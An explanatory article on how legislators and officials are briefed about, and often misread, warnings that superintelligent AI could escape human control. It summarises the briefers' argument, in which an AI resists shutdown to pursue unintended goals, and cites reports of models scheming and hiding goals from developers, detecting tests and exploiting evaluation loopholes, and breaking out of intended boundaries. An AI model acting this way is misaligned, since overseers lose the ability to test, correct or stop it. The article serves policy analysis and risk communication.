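# How government officials receive and misunderstand warnings about superintelligent AI

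## Who briefs officials about superintelligence, and what they say

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have been meeting legislators, ministers and their staff to warn them about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system. The briefers' central claim is that people could lose control of one, leaving nobody able to direct it, correct it or shut it down. Many add that this could kill all or nearly all humans, and the field calls the probability of that outcome "extinction risk". The officials rarely have training in AI, and a briefing usually lasts less than an hour. Most briefers come with an "ask", a specific action they want from the official, such as signing a statement or sponsoring a bill.

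The warning is older than the campaigns:

- July 2017: Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, tells US state governors that AI is the greatest risk civilisation faces, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017).
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- Summer 2023: Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, is setting up nine forums to teach senators about AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*.
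- Late 2024 to mid-May 2025: ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, briefs over 70 UK parliamentarians, by the count of García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.
- April 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders streams a panel of American and Chinese researchers from the Capitol, an event that Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) covers.

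Briefers still rely on the 2023 statement on AI risk, whose signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. But it doesn't include odds, a policy proposal or an explanation of how extinction would come about, so a briefer who quotes it still has to make the whole argument.

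### The argument for loss of control

That argument starts from what the companies are trying to do. On the Sanders panel the physicist Max Tegmark said that AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. (He meant systems that would outperform humans at every job, which is a slightly different bar from the one above. Definitions vary, and they vary more for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual tasks.)

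Briefers next explain how engineers make these systems. Engineers set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, run enormous quantities of text and other data through it, and let an algorithm nudge the numbers until the outputs score well. Further rounds of training reward the behaviour the company wants. The result is a file of numbers that no person wrote, and its behaviour can include things no person asked for. Officials often don't know this. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her later account of the same campaign, García Martínez writes that UK parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

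Briefers say that developers therefore cannot fully explain or direct what they have made. An engineer can read every number in the model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Testing helps, but it has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

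The last step is a prediction about what happens if training leaves a very capable system with a goal its makers didn't intend. Whatever the goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and has more resources and influence. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody built in malice. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, lovkush's blog post on a House of Lords debate, describes this power-seeking route to disaster and a faster one, an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves its own algorithms and designs better successors too quickly for people to step in.

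These steps are not equally well supported. How companies train their systems is a matter of record, but the claim that a superintelligence would resist correction is an inference about a machine that does not exist, and the best available evidence comes from weaker ones. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which an advanced model broke through its intended boundaries and acted against real systems. It also raises the question of what instructions the models had received, because a badly specified test can produce behaviour that looks like defiance. Either way, the incidents fall well short of a system that nobody can shut down. Loss of control also does not by itself entail extinction.

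Some AI researchers reject the argument. One objection is that future AI will remain a tool, with no goals of its own that could make it resist correction. Another is that present methods may never produce AGI, or that AGI is too far away to worry about, a view shared by 42% of the experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). However, 77% of the same experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so doubt about the danger is often a matter of degree. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, so roughly half or more put it lower. The objection that AGI is far away weakens if progress stays fast, though Bengio and colleagues thought progress before 2030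 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate. The objection that AI will remain a tool depends on what kind of system training produces, which faster progress alone will not settle. An official who understands the argument and sides with these researchers is disagreeing with the briefer rather than misunderstanding.

### The briefers and their asks

Campaigners make the largest requests. ControlAI first asks parliamentarians to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but it ultimately wants a ban on superintelligence. It has drafted a bill for such a ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law. Only about three of ControlAI's nine to fifteen staff worked directly on UK parliamentary advocacy,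 according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. But Andrea, summing up the year for ControlAI, also credits its work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where witnesses included Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that warns about advanced AI.

Academic researchers share the worry, but they don't all ask officials for the same thing, and they may describe the danger differently. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park and makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which an official who acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. All four speakers on the Sanders panel agreed that the prominent warnings were not overstated, but their concerns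 differed. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, argued that present systems already pose catastrophic risks, and traced every threat back to human behaviour in the training data. Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, was more concerned with fragmented international rules.

Company heads are unusual briefers because they warn about the technology they are building. Musk told the governors that a firm that slows down alone will face shareholders asking why its competitor is moving faster, so regulators have to make every firm pause together. Others in his position could make the same argument, which is coherent but also convenient, because it lets a company keep going until the rules arrive. Staff have also begun to speak for themselves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an open letter in which over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies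 ask the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The same officials hear from the industry's lobbyists. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. García Martínez takes this figure from a US advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. Both are campaigners with an interest in showing how outnumbered they are, but even if the figure is only roughly right, it is far more than three people.

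Civil servants, think tanks and universities mostly brief officials on AI in general, and cover superintelligence as one topic among several, if at all. They also make requests of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology, the US think tank behind Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, wants more capacity to test AI systems inside and outside government. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which teaches congressional staff, tells them the country should keep investing in academic research.

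### The settings

Campaigners brief officials mainly in private meetings. García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35% and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Because the meetings are private, officials can ask basic questions without embarrassment, but most of what outsiders know about these conversations comes from the campaigners.

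In a public hearing, everyone is also talking to voters and the press. Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in a packed room, for more than two and a half hours. Russell likened humanity's response to AI to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. The Christian Science Monitor reported unusual agreement between the parties, but also that the Republican senator Josh Hawley doubted whether Congress would do anything. Nearly three years later, Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" of the extinction threat in the Senate. The Senate had held hearings on AI, so his complaint makes sense only as a judgement on how far they got.

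A classified briefing can draw on intelligence that outsiders don't have, and the public learns almost nothing about it beyond what members say afterwards. After two senators attended the same classified briefing, John Kennedy of Louisiana said AI could make lives better "if it doesn't kill us first", while Eric Schmitt of Missouri talked about staying ahead of China, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI*.

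Training courses give officials far more time, but divide it among many subjects. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists fifteen numbered sessions over three days in August, on subjects from chips and energy to classrooms and robots. One session has risk mitigation in its title, and none has superintelligence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at a keynote dinner. Speakers may well have raised loss of control under another heading, but a staff member could reasonably conclude that it is a minor topic.

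In role-played exercises, participants act as governments or companies and make decisions as an invented crisis unfolds, so they have to act on the danger rather than only hear about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on such exercises when they wrote their survey questions.

### What officials believed beforehand

Officials already have views about AI before anyone briefs them, but it is hard to say what those views are. Elected officials in US counties, towns and townships mostly expect AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades, and also to help innovation. Their worries are about what people will do with AI, so they are little evidence of whether the officials think a system could escape human control.

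In the UK, YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. With a sample that small, either figure could be off by seven points or more, but confidence was clearly low. Anecdotes from the US also suggest limited understanding. Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes, met a member of Congress in February 2025 who did not know that people cannot simply read the workings of a language model. Two months later, Mass_Driver met a district office director who wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

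Officials have since become much more used to AI, but that doesn't mean they understand the warning. *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), published by Axios in April, reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Officials' worries still vary widely. At a House subcommittee roundtable that month, one member feared that federal workers were feeding sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about AI-generated pornography using real people's likenesses, and a third worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by Rep. Min's office, describes a turn towards existential concerns, but these fears are very different from the campaigners'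 argument.

In the newest survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked US national security practitioners directly about loss of control. They collected 111 responses between April and July 2026, 87% of them from people who were serving or had served in government. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half between 15% and 75%, but 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. Most expected AGI-like systems by 2032.

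These people are not typical officials, however. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and sent 350 invitations. More than 93% of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. The survey is good evidence that some experienced security officials are concerned about loss of control, but it is a poor guide to how common that concern is in a legislature or a ministry.

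The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misstates the report's central figure. It says that 33% of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median probability, meaning that half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or higher. The median doesn't show how many of them expect it to happen.

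## What happens in the meetings

Two campaigners have described their briefings in detail, one in Washington and one in the UK. Akash Wasil was working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety when he went to Washington in May 2023, and by the end of June he had held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is an interview about the trip, in which hath questions Wasil. Wasil had done little policy work before. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, the field that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, the great majority of whom had never spoken to congressional staff. Most thought the work was important and neglected, but one prominent person asked him not to do it.

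García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed her first 70 or so UK parliamentarians to ask them to put their names to a statement. Her purpose was narrower than that of Wasil, who wanted to alert congressional offices and also learn how they thought about AI.

### Getting in

Both campaigners relied on cold emails. Wasil wrote in bulk to staff who handled technology policy. His short email named his organisation, described its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. The number of replies impressed him. He attributes this to timing, because AI had suddenly become a hot topic that few people in Congress knew much about, and he doubts that any other issue would have got him so many meetings.

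García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which worked, but slowly. She also wrote to people with no known interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When people didn't answer, she wrote again, because she thought a busy office deals with whatever is at the top of the inbox. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested too.

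Other groups now teach volunteers to do the same. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* ranks an in-person meeting with a member of Congress's Washington office above an online one, and both above a meeting with the district office. It also tells volunteers to look up the member's committees and past statements so they can connect AI to something the member already works on.

Neither Wasil nor García Martínez reports how many people ignored the emails or declined to meet, so readers can't tell how unusual the officials who agreed were.

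### Who is in the room

A congressional office usually has a chief of staff at the top, followed by a legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and then interns and fellows. Most of Wasil's meetings were with assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Staff introduced him to two members of Congress. Job titles are an imperfect guide to influence because, as Akash and hath discuss, a member who trusts an intern on a technical subject may rely heavily on that intern's advice.

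In the UK, García Martínez mostly met the parliamentarians themselves. Just over a third of the first group were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. She held only eight further meetings with staff alone. Two people from ControlAI usually attended.

Staffing probably explains much of this difference. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four. Members of the Lords often have fewer, and some have none. A parliamentarian who gets an email about AI may therefore have nobody to send to a meeting or to read up on the subject afterwards. Staff often told García Martínez that they wanted to learn more but didn't have the time.

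She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, meaning they occasionally used a chatbot for a simple job, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Her estimate is an impression from conversation, but Wasil's experience in Washington was similar. He met people who had 100 other priorities and were eager to learn what a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

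A third campaigner, Jason Green-Lowe, reports much the same. He directed the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and held 406 congressional meetings in its first two years. He writes that many staff had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that others had never heard anyone make the argument calmly and simply enough that they wanted to consider it.

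Party affiliation mattered less than the campaigners expected. García Martínez found that aspects of a parliamentarian's background, such as training in computer science, past work on related legislation or a child with a job in technology, mattered more. Wasil found no trait that predicted sympathy, but he counted only about four strong allies, too few to reveal a pattern.

### The conversation

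García Martínez's briefings lasted 45 minutes. The Center for AI Policy's lasted 30, but its staff met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Wasil doesn't say how long his were.

He started by asking whether the staff member had questions or would rather hear about his work. Usually they wanted him to begin. He introduced himself and the Center for AI Safety, said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined some ideas for regulating it, including a licensing regime for the most powerful systems. After his organisation published its statement on extinction risk, he cited that too. Then he took questions. Some people asked more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how the US could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

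Wasil rarely made superintelligence the main point. He listed loss of control among several threats, and he says he would give it more emphasis if he were starting again. This limits what his account can show about how officials receive the warning. He expected staff to treat extinction as science fiction and was surprised by how open-minded they were. Some said they worried about something like Skynet, the rogue military AI in the *Terminator* films. But a staff member who agrees that AI could cause global security problems hasn't necessarily accepted that a machine might resist its makers.

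García Martínez raises extinction directly. She tells officials that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing this risk a global priority, and hands over their names. If she made the claim herself that AI could wipe out humanity, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. One parliamentarian reading the list remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. Some listeners are uncomfortable to see that the people building the technology have signed. She tells them that she felt the same, and that it made her ask what was driving the concern. This lets her explain how companies develop these systems and why people might lose control of them.

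She then presents evidence, such as a 2024 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system works towards its own goal while hiding this from its developers. She pairs the paper with a newspaper article on the same research. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must pass safety checks before anyone may use them. To show that voters care, she cites a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She brings press cuttings too, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them.

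She keeps all this simple because a parliamentarian who supports the campaign will have to explain that support to colleagues and constituents, and can't do so with an argument they only half remember. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of her account, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, said civil servants had similarly told him to explain things as if to a 12-year-old, even to the junior minister responsible for the field, and to leave the politician with one or two points. Simplifying the message helps it spread, but also makes it harder to tell who has understood it, because a parliamentarian can repeat that "AI is grown, not built" without being able to say why that would make it dangerous.

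The meeting ends with a request to the official. García Martínez used to wait until she had explained the problem to make hers, but one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She says she now mentions possible next steps earlier, so that the problem doesn't seem overwhelming or irrelevant.

Wasil faced a similar demand. Staff kept asking whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He had been working on a response of more than 20 pages to the federal request for comments. Akash and hath discuss what he would do differently. Mostly, he would prepare a short draft bill, a much shorter response, a one-page summary to use from the first meeting, and business cards.

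Afterwards he sent the finished response to everyone he had met, with a personal note where the meeting had gone especially well. A minority wrote back with questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals with him, and he thinks most of the trip's impact came from those people. García Martínez's meetings were also mostly first meetings. Only about one in fifteen up to February 2026 was a return visit, so most of the parliamentarians she met had 45 minutes with her and afterwards relied on what they remembered.

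### What the campaigns achieved

About 10% of offices told Wasil that their member was very interested in AI and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He found about four strong allies, staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation. One was a Republican and three were Democrats. More often he met people who seemed genuinely concerned but had no plans to work on the problem and were glad someone else was.

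ControlAI measures success by signatures, and its conversion rate depends on which lawmakers are counted in the denominator. García Martínez (2025) writes that one in three of the lawmakers she met backed the campaign. lgonza and a co-author (2026) assessed the same work and reported a conversion rate of about 48.5%, with 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

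| Figure | Who counts as a success | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (May 2025) | Lawmakers who backed the campaign | All lawmakers met, a little over 70 |
| 48.5% (May 2026) | Lawmakers who signed after a meeting | Lawmakers met who were not already supporters |
| 8.9% (May 2026) | All 125 signatories | All UK parliamentarians, including the devolved legislatures |

The 48.5% figure excludes parliamentarians who already supported the campaign before their meeting, and those who signed by email or before the meeting began. Those exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of a meeting. But the figure covers only parliamentarians who had agreed to meet. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the campaign started with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and fewer than one in ten of them have signed.

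Meetings also can't easily account for all the signatures. lgonza puts the number of meetings at just over 160. If each was with a different parliamentarian who hadn't yet signed, then at a rate of 48.5% they would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. The assessment attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents. Meetings with several parliamentarians at once would explain some of the others, and colleagues may account for much of the rest. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody else had signed and the risk seemed greater. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing others, and MPs found it easier to join when people they trusted already had. So a sizeable minority of the coalition may have signed without a briefing changing their minds.

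The rise from a third to nearly a half may not mean that the briefings improved. On the same rough assumptions, about 60% of meetings after May 2025 would have needed to succeed to raise the average to 48.5%. Better explanations may have helped, as may the growing list of colleagues who had signed. Some parliamentarians who were briefed early may also have signed months later, too late for the first count.

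ControlAI's North American figures count briefings, not supporters. lgonza reports that in about nine months the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress (about 3% of its 535 voting members) and staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI's US page puts the total at over 100 "members of Congress and staff", which a reader could easily take for a much larger number of politicians. In Canada, a single staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. That is fast for one person and suggests that getting meetings doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Westminster, but it is little evidence of what the Canadian lawmakers concluded.

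The wording of the UK statement also affects what can be inferred from a signature. Signatories first note that eminent people have called extinction risk a global priority, which a parliamentarian could accept without sharing those people's fear. They then claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", which is a real commitment but stops short of predicting extinction. Finally, they ask the government to keep its existing promise of binding regulation. Someone who mainly wants AI companies regulated could sign in good conscience.

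Even so, signing meant something. When ControlAI showed the draft to a number of MPs and staff, they predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but over 100 parliamentarians did.

An official who signs a warning about AI may still not be ready to legislate on it. US congressman Ted Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, and lgonza could find no other sitting legislator who had endorsed a warning that AI could cause human extinction by the time ControlAI began its campaign. POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes him the following year, when he was co-chairing the House task force on AI. He said "maybe we should be scared" of the most advanced models, but that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Lieu remembered and understood the warning but didn't think it was enough to base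 a law on.

### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly all of these numbers come from the people whose work they describe. The signature count is the most reliable, because ControlAI asks parliamentarians to take a public stance, and anyone listed wrongly could object. Outsiders can't check the conversion rate this way, because it depends on ControlAI's own record of private meetings.

lgonza's assessment is only partly independent. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They took their data on the campaign from ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors declare all of this and list the weaknesses of their analysis at some length. They also conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective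 options for people worried about extinction, so readers should treat the assessment as a well-documented case for the campaign.

Politeness is a more basic problem because it affects what the briefers themselves believe. Wasil and García Martínez point out that officials and their staff almost never tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. One reader of Wasil's account, who says he tried similar work in Washington in 2018, claims that many offices hire staff for their skill at pretending to listen. Briefers can therefore learn very little from a nod, a page of notes or a warm goodbye.

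Both campaigners look for actions instead, such as making an introduction, offering to host an event in Parliament or sharing a draft that the office is working on. These are better evidence than compliments, but some require more of the official than others. Passing a visitor on to a colleague can be just a kind way to end a meeting. Sharing unpublished work takes some trust, and signing a public statement exposes a politician to ridicule. None of these actions shows that the official could explain how people might lose control of an AI system. To find that out, a briefer would have to ask the official to describe the argument in their own words, preferably some weeks later.

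Self-selection biases the results in the same direction. Officials who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more curious or more worried than those who don't, and Wasil was writing to staff at a time of unusual interest. Officials' remarks in other settings are a useful check. At the House roundtable in April 2026, according to the account posted by Rep. Min's office, the Republican Eric Burlison opened by praising the AI industry and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A campaigner's count of meetings may include few officials like him.

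The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 would have come to support regulation anyway. AI became far more visible between late 2024 and May 2026, and García Martínez attributes some of the change to deepfakes and the pace of development. lgonza answers that parliamentarians have acknowledged extinction risk this strongly only in the UK, where ControlAI has done most of its work. That is suggestive, but the UK differed from other countries in other ways, and its parliamentarians had already heard something about the subject. The UK had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up an AI safety institute, and in early 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, publicly called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic".

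The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. ControlAI signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and about 45 for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill. This is decent evidence that a small team gathered names quickly. But the campaigns asked for different things in different decades, and none of them shows what UK parliamentarians would have thought about AI without the briefings. A fairer test would be to find officials who agree to be briefed, brief a randomly chosen half, and then question both halves before briefing the rest. ControlAI could do this in its next hundred meetings at little extra cost.

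Meanwhile, people are repeating the results without these caveats. *Cheat Sheet*, a set of notes for volunteers meeting US legislators, describes ControlAI's lessons as coming from "140+ congressional briefings". The lessons came from the UK, where briefers usually met the politician rather than a junior assistant.

### Whether the people who attend have power

The same reader of Wasil's account also objected that the members of Congress who are easiest to meet matter least. He estimated that roughly 20% of members hold more than 80% of the power. The less powerful half are easy to reach, he said, because their staff are there to meet as many people as possible and make them feel heard. He argued that the real decisions about bills happen in committees, which Wasil had not mentioned, and depend above all on the committee chairs.

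In his reply to the comment below the dialogue between Akash and hath, Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important. A bill normally goes to a committee before the full House or Senate can vote on it, he explained, and the chair largely decides which bills the committee discusses. A bill also needs at least one committee member who will push for it, and many fail because nobody does. AI has no committee of its own, so a briefer has to guess which committee will get a bill, though Wasil thought a briefer could usually narrow it down to between one and three in each chamber. Wasil understood the process, but his reply doesn't show that the people he had met could influence it.

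Green-Lowe concedes that even the most unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because humouring visitors is easier than offending them. But he says his own group routinely had several meetings with legislative directors and with the lawyers who advise committees, and that these people came back to ask for its opinion. He also says three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. He doesn't name them because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders have to take his word for it. He was appealing for donations at the time, with the group about 30 days from closing, so he had a strong reason to stress its influence.

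UK figures in lgonza's assessment give the objection some support. From late 2024 to late 2025, departments recorded at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The assessment cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the industry's main targets are ministers and senior officials, while ControlAI's are backbench MPs and members of the Lords, who hold no government office. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, and backbenchers can propose amendments and call debates, though they can't make the government accept either.

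A commenter on García Martínez's account drew a gloomier conclusion from her success. If a small group with no money could move so many officials in 45 minutes, he argued, then lobbyists who can offer positive incentives should be able to move more of them, and further. Another reader replied that this treats parliamentarians like ducklings that follow whoever reaches them first, and that a committed interest group can win against richer opponents. Some evidence from Washington supports the first view. POLITICO reports that, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced AI was really so dangerous. Those lawmakers may have been persuaded by the serious arguments on that side, but a briefer who sees an official only once is unlikely to find out whether they were.

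## How officials turn the warning into a familiar problem

People often make sense of a new danger by treating it as one they already know. Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* describes interviews with Americans from around 1990. Most had heard of the greenhouse effect, but they explained it using what they already believed about the ozone layer, air pollution, photosynthesis and the weather. They readily accepted that human activity could change the climate, so they believed the warning but misunderstood it. An official can do the same with a warning about superintelligence.

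This kind of confusion can fade. *Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) compared educated Americans' answers to the same survey in 1992 and 2009. The 1992 group often confused climate change with ozone depletion, while the 2009 group rarely did. But the surveys were seventeen years apart, and many briefers think they have much less time.

### The mental-models approach

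Kempton's interviewees were relying on a mental model, the set of beliefs about how something works that a listener uses to interpret new information. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, built a method of risk communication around this idea. Their rule is to tell people what they need to know but don't already know. They argue that communicators break this rule remarkably often by asking technical experts what the public should hear and then passing the draft around the office for approval. If the audience misses the point, the communicators conclude that the audience is stupid or hysterical.

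Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, which Fischhoff co-wrote, divides the method into five steps:

1. Ask the people facing a decision what they want and what their options are, then ask scientists what they know that bears on it.
2. Draw the scientists' knowledge as a diagram, with arrows showing which factors affect which outcomes. This is the "expert mental model".
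3. Interview members of the audience with open questions, so that they explain the subject in their own terms.
4. Compare the two models and look for gaps in both.
5. Write a message that deals with those gaps, and test it by asking people to think aloud while they read it.

The method works best when it reveals a mistaken belief that affects what people do. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, interviewees assumed that it contaminated a home for years, as toxic waste would. In fact radon is easy to deal with. A homeowner who thinks the contamination is permanent has little reason to test for it, and more statistics about lung cancer won't change that.

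Beliefs about causes also affect which policies people want. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the causes of climate change predicted which policy they preferred for limiting it. Most of this research is about the general public, but *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (Sterman, 2011) describes widespread confusion about climate among policymakers too. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the method to public decisions about emerging technologies.

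The briefers' argument about loss of control can be roughly compared with beliefs that officials and their staff have voiced. Such remarks are a poor substitute for interviews, because nobody asked most of the speakers to explain themselves, but they show where the two models differ.

| What the briefer argues | What the listener may believe instead | What the listener may then decide |
|---|---|---|
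| People could lose the ability to direct AI | Employers will use AI to replace workers | Pay for retraining |
| The danger comes from systems far more capable than today's | AI is the chatbot I tried last year | Ignore the subject |
| A system may resist correction because that helps it reach a goal | Only a conscious or evil machine would resist | Dismiss the warning as science fiction |
| Developers may miss the danger, or carry on because rivals will | The company's board will step in | Leave safety to the companies |
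| A capable system could stop people from switching it off | Somebody can always switch it off | Wait until something goes wrong |

The comparison with radon is limited because experts broadly agree about radon, but AI researchers don't agree about loss of control. The left-hand column therefore shows how the people giving the warning understand the risk, not how the whole field does. The expert's understanding can also have gaps. In Kenya, food safety experts couldn't understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry until they learned from interviews that customers were afraid of the disinfectant. A briefer who hears the same "wrong" answer from ten officials should consider whether the officials have noticed something the argument leaves out.

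### Where officials leave the argument

The best-documented case of an official turning the warning into a familiar problem comes from a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, gives the whole exchange.

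Reading the sentence this way removes the warning's central claim. When a company replaces its staff with software, the software does what the company wants, and people remain in charge of it, even if they are the wrong people. This reading also makes the problem much more familiar, because governments have long dealt with unemployment.

Altman didn't correct him. He talked about jobs and said that the jobs of the future would be great (CNN, 2023). He also said it was important to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and that people have a great deal of control over it. He was describing a product already on sale, although Blumenthal had asked about superhuman machine intelligence. Christina Montgomery of IBM spoke next, also about jobs.

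After making his own points about employment, the third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction or loss of control. Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator asked about elections.

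Blumenthal may have used the quotation to get to his own subject rather than misunderstood it. His wording was tentative, and in his opening remarks he had already described mass unemployment as perhaps his biggest nightmare. Altman is harder to excuse, because he knew what he had meant, had two chances to say it, and signed the statement on extinction risk later that month.

Blumenthal's later remarks leave it unclear what he had understood. At another hearing of the same subcommittee, he said that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy" and was already "here and now", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Someone worried about either superintelligence or voice cloning could have said that.

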